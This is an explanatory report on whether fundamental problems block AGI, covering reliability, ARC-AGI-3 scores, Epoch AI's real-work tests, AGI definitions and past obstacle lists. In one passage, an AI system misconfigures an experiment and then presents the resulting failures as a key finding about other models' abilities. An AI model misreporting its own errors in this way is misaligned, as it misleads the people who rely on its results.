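A good plan can still fail if it has many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. With 99% success per step, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. With 99.9% success per step, it completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. Bouchard says many jobs need 99.999% reliability. To complete the 100-step task that often, the agent could make only about one error in ten million steps.

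By the same formula, an agent that makes errors one-tenth as often can handle tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Gains in reliability that look small can therefore produce large gains in task horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate).

People also make many mistakes, but they finish long projects because they notice and fix their errors. The calculation doesn't hold if an agent can do the same. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

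An agent can also start again. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 99% of the time, and the agent can identify a successful attempt if it has a reliable test. Programmers have such tests for much of their code, and mathematicians have software that checks proofs line by line. That software helps explain why AI systems can now produce long proofs.

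Repairs depend on conditions that are often missing in real work. Most importantly, something has to recognise the error. Some actions also can't be undone. An agent can rerun a program, but it can't unsend an email. Retrying doesn't help either if every attempt is based on the same misunderstanding.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a study of whether AI could do the research group Epoch AI's own work. In one example, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It needed to check whether its own set-up had caused the failures, because careful work on the later steps could not have fixed the experiment.

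So the formula does not prove that language models can't do long tasks. Reliability still falls short but is improving wherever a computer can easily detect errors and the agent can undo them. The evidence is less reassuring where an agent has to recognise its own unfamiliar mistakes.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The most closely watched test of generalisation is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The foundation's co-founder François Chollet created the first test in the series in 2019. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do, what the shapes represent or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and carry out a plan. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones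 combine ideas from the earlier ones.

The designers tried to rule out shortcuts. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test for whether two games are too alike. They probably are if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. The designers also checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first.

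For the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Since people who failed the level do not count, the baseline is somewhat more demanding than an average person's performance. A system that completes a level in more actions than the baseline scores

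(*h* / *a*)²,

where *h* is the human number of actions and *a* is the system's. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore keeps only 25% of the credit. The squaring makes low scores easy to misread. A system that solved every level but took ten times as many actions as people do would score just 1%.

Scores were very low at first, and the best of the leading models scored 0.51% in March. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%. In the April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". It also argued that the models, unlike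 people, can reason only in subjects they know a lot about.

By July the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was puzzled that a model which had solved long-standing mathematical problems did so badly at simple puzzles, and found that the software connecting the model to the games caused much of the trouble. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company let the model keep its reasoning between moves and condense old material when its context filled up. Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

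Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one run with those features, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games.

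Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives newer scores, published on December 4:

| Model | Standard software | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Training on very similar games could explain some of this rise. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 on grids of plain numbers, the model referred to the colours the benchmark assigns to those numbers, although nobody had told it about them. But familiarity can't explain why the same model does so much better with better software around it. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached about 99% on the public games, helped by a rule of rerunning the weakest games and keeping the better score.

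Smaller systems have improved as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on a freely downloadable model, which ran without internet access for nine hours on a single graphics processor. It tried short batches of moves and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, about ten times the best leading model's score on the official test in July. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

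That suggests AI systems are not missing a fundamental principle, at least for games of this kind. The foundation does not regard Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Its next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas. But weakness at unfamiliar puzzles, which had looked like a fundamental limit, turned out to be a shortfall that shrank within months.

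### Messy work

Much paid work is less tidy than a puzzle. The goal is vague, the relevant information is scattered, other people are involved, and no computer can say whether the result is any good. Current models might struggle with such work because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs answers that a computer can check. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current models can automate a field if they have enough background knowledge of it and it provides exact feedback on what is correct. Programming meets that condition, unlike managing a café.

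In an episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin (2026) called the nature of this gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He thought the year's evidence of faster progress was impressive but less decisive than it looked, partly because models still struggled with complex tasks in the real world. Attempts to measure the gap include simulated vending machine businesses, a "village" of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

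Epoch AI measured this more systematically by giving models the group's own work. Mantell and Stewart describe a first round in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used a rubric listing the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

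Hong and colleagues explain that models may satisfy the easy requirements and miss the hard ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that they are 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. Given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. If an employee had submitted the models' work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

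In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a round with newer models, which Epoch AI graded by hand. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the index Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that needs to catch its own mistakes.

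Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, sees the same unevenness. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Fable 5.2 almost AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds the remaining gaps harder to describe than before because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

This may mean that the models lack judgement, and that judgement requires a way to learn without an answer key. It may instead mean that developers haven't yet built enough practice environments for messy work, and will build them wherever it is profitable. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that money will determine which fields come next, because collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive. If so, automation would spread field by field without a new principle, but might never reach work too rare or vague to be worth the cost.

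The two rounds of Epoch AI's study partly support both readings. If scores from the two rounds are comparable, the Claude models rose from 65% to 82% within about a month, while OpenAI's stayed at 65% from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. Messy work is therefore the hardest of these problems to classify. The shortfall is shrinking for some models, but no result yet shows that current methods can close it.

An average score is also a poor guide to when a model will be able to do a whole task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each of them independently 82% of the time. It will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, that rises to 60%, and at 99% to 90%. Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern probably holds roughly, so a model can improve for a long time while its work remains unacceptable, then become usable quite quickly. Epoch AI has already removed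 one task, making basic charts, from its study because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

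## Must these problems be solved first, or can they be bypassed?

Nobody has fully solved any of Bouchard's six problems, but that alone doesn't tell us that AGI has to wait for them. The obstacle claim rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. AGI requires a certain ability, such as continual learning.
2. Current methods cannot produce that ability.
3. So somebody has to find a new idea before AGI can arrive.

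The conclusion follows only if "current methods" covers everything developers can do without a new idea. That includes making models bigger, reinforcement learning, note-taking software and techniques nobody has yet tried at full scale. A sceptic who shows that bigger models won't learn continually has shown only that developers must also do something else, which they may already know how to do. To conclude that AGI is not a credible near-term prospect, the sceptic needs reasons to think both that a new idea is required and that it will take a long time to find.

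People were arguing about these premises before large language models became famous. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts, from machine learning researchers to neuroscientists and philosophers, about the limitations of deep learning, and they named 40. Pessimists took a limitation such as poor handling of grammar as a sign that some insight was missing. Optimists thought either that deep learning would overcome the limitation or that intelligence was possible despite it, so they rejected one premise or the other.

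Cremer traced much of the disagreement to five open questions: whether neural networks form abstract concepts, whether they generalise well enough to justify optimism, whether they can build causal models of the world and need to, whether planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough, and whether a system must learn by intervening in the real world. The interviews are now dated, and few people would still list grammar as a limitation. But one of her cautions still applies. She kept each expert's own wording, and several of the 40 limitations looked like the same problem under different names, so a long list of obstacles is weak evidence that many separate ideas are missing.

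### Does AGI have to learn as people do?

Sometimes an ability is necessary for AGI only because of how someone has defined AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The paper's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on human test results, and gives each a tenth of the total score. It assesses two OpenAI models on the kinds of task that psychologists give to people.

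| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

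Long-term memory storage is close to what this report calls continual learning. In the sample questions, a system must recall an address mentioned earlier in the day, or format a balance sheet to match a standard discussed that week. Neither model earned a point. Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and in October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

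On this definition, a system without long-term memory can't be AGI, however good it is at everything else. But the definition doesn't settle how useful such a system would be. With full marks for the other nine abilities, it would score 90%. It might transform the economy, or it might be like an employee who forgets everything overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something closer to the forgetful employee. They say the system would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they advise people to look at the whole profile of scores as well as the total.

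*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same two models so that strengths can't make up for gaps. One of its measures is the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. A system that scores 100 on one ability and 0 on another has an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 0. GPT-5's working memory gets full marks for text and zero for sound. Across the four kinds of working memory, its ordinary average is 43.8 and its geometric mean is 1.9, which is above zero only because the calculation replaces the zero score with a tiny positive number.

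An ordinary average makes sense if abilities can substitute for one another, and a geometric mean if each is indispensable. Neither score can show whether memory is indispensable, because choosing either average means assuming an answer.

People care about AGI mostly for its effects, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat separately. They use "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, and "Recursive AI" for one that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. They say either could arrive before or after AGI. A sceptic who relies on their definition could therefore be right about AGI and still be surprised by a jump in capability.

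Whether AI needs a particular ability to have a particular effect depends on the work involved, and the answer differs among Bouchard's problems. Accountancy doesn't depend on learning from video. A model's poor data efficiency in pretraining matters little to its users if the developer pays for pretraining only once. Reliability matters most where nobody checks the result. The case for necessity is strongest for continual learning, because much of an experienced employee's value comes from knowledge of one firm's clients, systems and past mistakes, which no training set contains. But the employer only needs that knowledge to be available next month, whether it is stored in the model's weights or in a file.

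### Doing the same job another way

Developers already work around several missing abilities. They use notes in place of lasting memory, search tools to compensate for unreliable recall, and repeated attempts with an automatic check to compensate for mistakes on the first try. These workarounds can bring large gains. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with OpenAI's own memory features.

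Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that these create a brittle illusion of generality. In their view, long context windows are an inefficient and expensive substitute for memory, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They think looking things up in documents hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that updates as it works.

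Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a similar complaint. In an April 2026 interview, Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he agreed that developers were holding memory together with "duct tape". He said that even a system that could store everything perfectly would have to use resources to find what matters for the decision at hand. He also estimated that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, an assistant that watched someone's sixteen waking hours every day for a month would take in about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly 700 times the capacity of a two-million-token window. He thinks the answer is to store only what is important, as the brain does.

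The objection that workarounds are contortions combines two complaints. One is that a workaround isn't the real ability, which matters only if AGI has to resemble a human mind. The other is that workarounds fail on longer jobs, which can be tested.

The results so far are mixed. Agents that could keep notes still failed to finish most of the projects in the Continual Learning Exam, though probably in part because they lacked skill rather than memory. In ByteDance's EdgeBench, agents kept improving for hours on a single task. Neither test covers the weeks of accumulated context that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. A sceptic can fairly add that notes work well for people because people also have a memory, and that someone with only notes might get through the day but couldn't run an office.

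### Getting more from known techniques

An old idea may also go further than expected. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights could supply the missing memory, and they give low-rank adaptation, introduced in 2021, as an example. That technique can't yet handle large changes in skill. If developers could extend it to handle them, the most significant bottleneck in the paper would turn out to have been an engineering problem.

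A score of zero also doesn't show that current methods have reached their limit. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in 2023, and GPT-5 scored seven out of ten two years later. Part of that improvement probably came from the training behind reasoning models, which AI Frontiers counts as a "standard breakthrough". Whether the improvement needed a new idea therefore depends on how large an advance must be to count as one.

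Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and several colleagues take a position between the two camps in *From AGI to ASI*, a report described in Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告：从AGI到ASI,世界可能进入"连续爆炸"时代*. They argue that just scaling up today's pretrained transformers won't be enough for AGI, but note that researchers are already trying to add almost unlimited context, continual learning and more robust decision-making. They use "paradigm shift" for bigger changes, such as brain-like hardware or pretraining based on reinforcement learning. They consider such shifts hard to predict and accept that AGI might need one.

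Bouchard objects, as Deutsch does, that a trend is no guide to the future unless one can explain it. Deutsch illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's story about a chicken. The farmer feeds it every day, and it concludes that he always will, until the day he wrings its neck. More days of observation would only have made the chicken more confident. It needed to know why the farmer was feeding it. Similarly, we can't tell from the curve alone whether a benchmark score that has risen for three years will keep rising.

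This is a good reason not to read a date for AGI off a graph. But the claim that current methods cannot produce continual learning is also a forecast, so it needs an explanation just as much. Sceptics can explain why particular ways of training fail: training on a new task overwrites weights that an old task depends on, and penalising every wrong pixel makes a network draw a blurred average. But researchers already have partial remedies for both problems, and nobody has shown why every combination of known techniques must fail.

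Without such an explanation, Deutsch's objection leaves us uncertain in both directions, which is a much weaker conclusion than "not credible". One of Cremer's more optimistic interviewees made this point about forecasts for the next ten years: "Someone predicting a 0.1% probability of success has insufficient model uncertainty." If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the optimists understand AI correctly, and the optimists put the chance of success at 50%, that person's own estimate must be at least 0.5%, even if success is impossible on every other view. To estimate 0.1%, they would have to be at least 99.8% sure that the optimists are wrong.

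### Leaving the missing idea to AI

If AGI still requires a new idea, AI systems might find it or help people find it sooner. Alexander uses a rule of thumb that puts the median wait for another advance as big as the transformer at nine years. If AI doubled the speed of the relevant research, including the experiments, that would fall to four and a half. This would only work if AI became useful in research before it had the missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this when they say that Recursive AI could arrive before AGI.

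Bouchard answers that AGI can't invent itself. Lerchner, one of Legg's co-authors, makes a more specific argument, which Wallstreetcn also describes. Today's systems learn from concepts that people have already formed. They are good at recombining these but have no mechanism for discovering a completely new concept in raw data. Lerchner calls this the abstraction barrier. A modern model trained only on pre-Newtonian science would struggle to arrive at general relativity, even with as much data as models have now. New concepts would also need testing in physical experiments, so the speed of those experiments could limit how fast AI becomes more intelligent.

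Hassabis similarly distinguishes playing a game brilliantly from inventing one. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo astonished experts with its 37th move in a game of Go against a leading professional. Hassabis wants a system that could invent Go from a short description: a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn, fills an afternoon, and can't be mastered in a lifetime. He told Y Combinator that today's systems clearly can't do this and that something is probably missing, but added that perhaps nothing is missing and a creative enough person could already get such a result from them. By October he was proposing an "Einstein Test" for AGI, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He has often asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time.

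Even if the barrier exists, AGI may not require overcoming it. Legg and his colleagues discuss it mainly as an obstacle to superintelligence, which they define as outperforming tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. AGI might need only a new combination of existing ideas, which is largely what the transformer was. Earlier networks already used attention, the transformer's central method for weighing which parts of the input matter. AI research also has an advantage over physics because most of its experiments run on computers. They still take time and computing power, so even a tireless artificial researcher would have to wait for results.

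The evidence from 2026 supports a limited version of the reply. AI systems helped produce new mathematics, so it is hard to argue that they can't contribute anything new, but people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. When Epoch AI gave models its own research tasks, the models mostly reused existing ideas. AI is therefore more likely to shorten the search for a missing idea than to complete it alone. A shorter search would still undermine a forecast that assumes research will continue at its past speed.

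### What researchers expect

Sceptics can point to a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. It had 475 respondents, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That question covered only scaling, but laboratories also change how they train models, how models store information and what software surrounds them. Someone who expected scaling combined with these changes to produce AGI within five years could still have answered "very unlikely". The result is good evidence that most respondents didn't expect scaling alone to produce AGI, but it doesn't show how long they thought the rest of the work would take.

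In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to the "age of research" with much bigger computers. He thought models generalised far worse than people and that current approaches would keep improving but fall short of AGI. Yet he expected a system that could learn as well as a human to arrive in about 5 to 20 years. He accepts that fundamental obstacles remain, but the low end of his range is soon enough to plan for.

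Hassabis is less sure that anything fundamental is missing. In the April interview, he said AGI would need continual learning, long-term reasoning, better memory and more consistent performance. He thought existing techniques might get there with incremental innovation, or one or two big ideas at most might still be missing, and he put the odds at "about 50-50". In an interview with Big Technology, he said that, if pushed, he would side with those who think one or two big innovations are still needed.

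Demis Hassabis's forecasts for AGI have changed faster than his list of unsolved problems. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and in April 2026 he said about 2030. In May he said it could come in four years or even sooner, because he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). By October he was saying 2028 or 2029, as 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports.

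Someone can consistently think that a big idea may be missing and that AGI may come within a few years. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI by the end of 2029 is 80% likely if nothing is missing and 20% likely if something is. If both possibilities are equally likely, the overall chance is 50%. The forecast therefore depends on how long a missing idea would take to find. Hassabis is not a neutral forecaster, because he leads a company that is trying to build AGI. 24matins also reports that he admits to using more urgent language so that governments, economists and the public will take the prospect more seriously.

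A broader group of forecasters expects a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's demanding standard for AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A workaround that did the job but exceeded that cost would therefore not count.

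The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Part of the gap between these dates and Hassabis's comes from the definition, since he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, not superiority to top professionals in every office job. The panel may also have been too cautious about the near term. The institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the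 research organisation METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so AI had nearly reached the forecast level with more than seven months to go.

The institute also asked how much AI would matter by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that it would be as important as agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. These add up to 35%, well above the roughly 20% chance they gave for AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because one figure adds averages and the other combines medians, but it suggests that many of these experts think AI could transform the world before it meets a strict definition of AGI.

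## What happened to the obstacles named in earlier years?

For decades, people have listed things AI can't do, and some of the lists are now old enough to check. The claim that fundamental problems still block artificial general intelligence depends on people being good at telling which weaknesses require a new research idea, which is harder than noticing the weaknesses.

Three lists of obstacles from 2018 to 2020 make a fair test, because they all predate GPT-3 and their writers had different aims. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thought the field had overrated deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, feared that people would lose control of very capable AI. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, considered this fear premature.

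### The three lists

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) described ten problems. Deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, and struggled to infer what a text left unstated. It was opaque, made little use of existing knowledge, couldn't separate causes from correlations, and assumed a stable world. People couldn't fully trust its answers, and engineers found it hard to build on.

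Marcus thought many of these problems came from a single weakness, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to repeat back even numbers written in binary. The networks then handled some even numbers they hadn't seen, but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would answer 14 (1110), because even numbers always end in 0 in binary and it had never seen an answer that ended in 1. The networks could fill in gaps between their examples but could not go beyond them, and Marcus saw no general solution to this within deep learning. He wanted researchers to combine deep learning with other techniques.

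Russell's list comes from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In an interview, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he named four abilities that still needed breakthroughs: really understanding language, directing one's own thinking toward useful questions, building new knowledge on old, and planning over long periods. He thought planning mattered most. The Go program AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of muscle commands, which people manage by thinking at dozens of levels at once.

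In February 2020, MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's article *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. It proposed four "canaries", milestones that would warn, when reached, that much more capable AI was on the way. They were AI that formulates its own learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people do, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Unlike Marcus and Russell, Etzioni listed signs of progress, so his items are easier to check.

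The table gives eleven items from the three lists. Its last column is a judgement, because developers usually change several things at once and publish little about which changes helped.

| Obstacle or canary | Where it stood at the end of 2026 | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from little data (Marcus) | Models can use a new word after one definition, but pretraining still takes far more text than a child hears | Scale |
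| Transfer to new situations (Marcus) | Strong on unfamiliar puzzle games, weaker on messy work | New training method, added tools |
| Common sense and unstated conclusions (Marcus, Russell) | Seldom a problem in ordinary text | Scale |
| Trustworthy answers (Marcus) | Errors are rarer but persist | New training method, added tools |
| Building new knowledge on old (Russell) | Some learning from notes; released models' weights stay fixed | Added tools |
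| Planning over long periods (Russell) | Hours of work towards clear goals, unreliable with vague ones | New training method, added tools |
| Managing one's own thinking (Russell) | Models reason at length before answering but often settle for a first attempt | New training method |
| Formulating learning problems (Etzioni) | Models do most of the steps; people usually choose the aim | New training method, added tools |
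| Driverless cars (Etzioni) | Taxi services in selected cities, with remote human help | Data and engineering |
| AI doctors (Etzioni) | Strong in simulated consultations, narrow pilots with real patients | Scale, new training method |
| Limited Turing tests (Etzioni) | Passed | Scale, new training method |

None of these changes came from replacing deep learning. The closest thing to a new principle is the training behind reasoning models, which taught models to work through a problem at length before answering. If that "standard breakthrough" counts as a new idea, Russell was right that planning and managing one's own thinking needed one, and it arrived about five years after his book. Otherwise, the changes in the table came without a new idea.

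Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had raised this possibility when he reviewed *Human Compatible*. He could imagine powerful AI coming from learning alone, without the breakthroughs Russell thought necessary, and he thought OpenAI and DeepMind were implicitly counting on that. Learning alone has since been enough for language and common sense, but not yet for building up knowledge over time, where models still depend on notes.

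In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) predicted that within a decade the field would probably swing back from pure deep learning towards systems assembled from modules based on logic and probability, partly because deep learning generalised badly. The decade isn't over, but so far the leading language models still rely on deep learning rather than such modules, apart from their use of tools. He did better on nearer developments. He thought progress in language might soon let search engines answer questions by reading almost everything people have written, and chatbots were doing something close to that within about a year.

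Several of Marcus's problems that aren't in the table have barely changed since 2018. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and engineers still can't guarantee how one will behave on inputs unlike those they tested. But neither problem has stopped companies from building more capable systems, so they look more like reasons for caution than obstacles to AGI.

### How the Winograd schemas fell

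The best documented case is a test of common sense that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in the early 2010s. It uses Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." A reader knows that "it" means the trophy, and that changing "large" to "small" would make "it" mean the suitcase. The grammar stays the same, so Levesque hoped that a machine would need some knowledge of objects and sizes to get both versions right.

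Etzioni tried a version on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. He told it that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa replied that it didn't know that one. Etzioni wrote that it is hard to believe AI is about to take over the world when it can't understand the word "it".

Scores were already rising by then. In a 2016 contest, the best entry got 58% of a related set of pronoun problems right. In a comment on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply to the article, a reader noted that GPT-2 had raised the best score for language models from 63% to 71% in 2019, while people scored about 92%. Three months after Etzioni's article, OpenAI reported 88% for GPT-3.

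Guessing gets half of these questions right, so the raw scores understate the change. If a system really knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is

score = *k* + ½(1 − *k*), so *k* = 2 × score − 1.

By this measure, the earlier systems scored 26%, GPT-2 scored 42%, GPT-3 scored 76% and people scored 84%. In about two years, language models went from less than a third of the human level to nine-tenths of it. OpenAI had made the network bigger and trained it on more text, without giving it a theory of everyday objects such as suitcases.

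But the test also had flaws. Many of the sentences were on the internet, and OpenAI found some of them in GPT-3's training data, although GPT-3 scored only a few points lower on the rest. Some schemas could also be solved by word association. In a sentence about lions eating zebras because "they" are predators, a system can choose the lions just because "lion" and "predator" often occur together.

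In 2019 researchers at Etzioni's own institute responded with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new problems, filtered to remove many that could be solved by word associations. The best system at the time scored 79%, compared with 94% for people, so part of the earlier success had come from using those associations. Scores on the harder set then rose too, and GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. In 2022 Marcus and four co-authors had declared the Winograd challenge defeated, while maintaining that common sense was still unsolved.

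### Cars, doctors and conversation

Driverless cars, one of Etzioni's canaries, have advanced over years with no clear moment at which the canary collapsed. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eight months after Etzioni's article. By the end of 2025 it was providing roughly 400,000 paid rides a week in several American cities.

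Waymo's safety record is good, but it is too short to show much about deaths. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries, though such crashes are rare enough that the exact figure is uncertain. In the US, there are about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so fewer than one death would be expected in 56.7 million miles even with human drivers.

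Etzioni would count this canary as fallen only when cars reach human-level driving, and people disagree about whether they have. Waymo operates in areas it has mapped in detail, while a licensed human can drive almost anywhere. Its cars also send requests for advice to remote staff in uncertain situations. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many cars sent confirmation requests at the same time, and some blocked the road until somebody answered. The cars drive well on their own most of the time, but the service still needs people for some of the unusual situations that Etzioni had in mind.

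AI doctors are at an earlier stage. Etzioni wanted a system that could interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues, and Google has tested part of that. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, its AMIE system and 20 family doctors held text consultations with actors playing patients. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated its consultations higher on most measures. The doctors don't usually consult by text, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

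Real users are harder for language models to help than actors are. In an Oxford study that gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 people, those who consulted older language models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time. The same models working alone did so about 95% of the time. People misread the advice or left out symptoms that a human doctor would have asked about.

Regulators have allowed AI to prescribe only in narrow cases. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that Utah was letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines in Utah. These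 pilots show that a state will let AI make a few of a doctor's many decisions.

Passing as human in conversation is the early warning sign that has most clearly appeared. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine and then guessed which was which. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without those instructions. The gap supports an old complaint that the Turing test measures how easily people are fooled. The philosopher John Etchemendy made this complaint to Etzioni in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), arguing that programs do well by misleading the judge.

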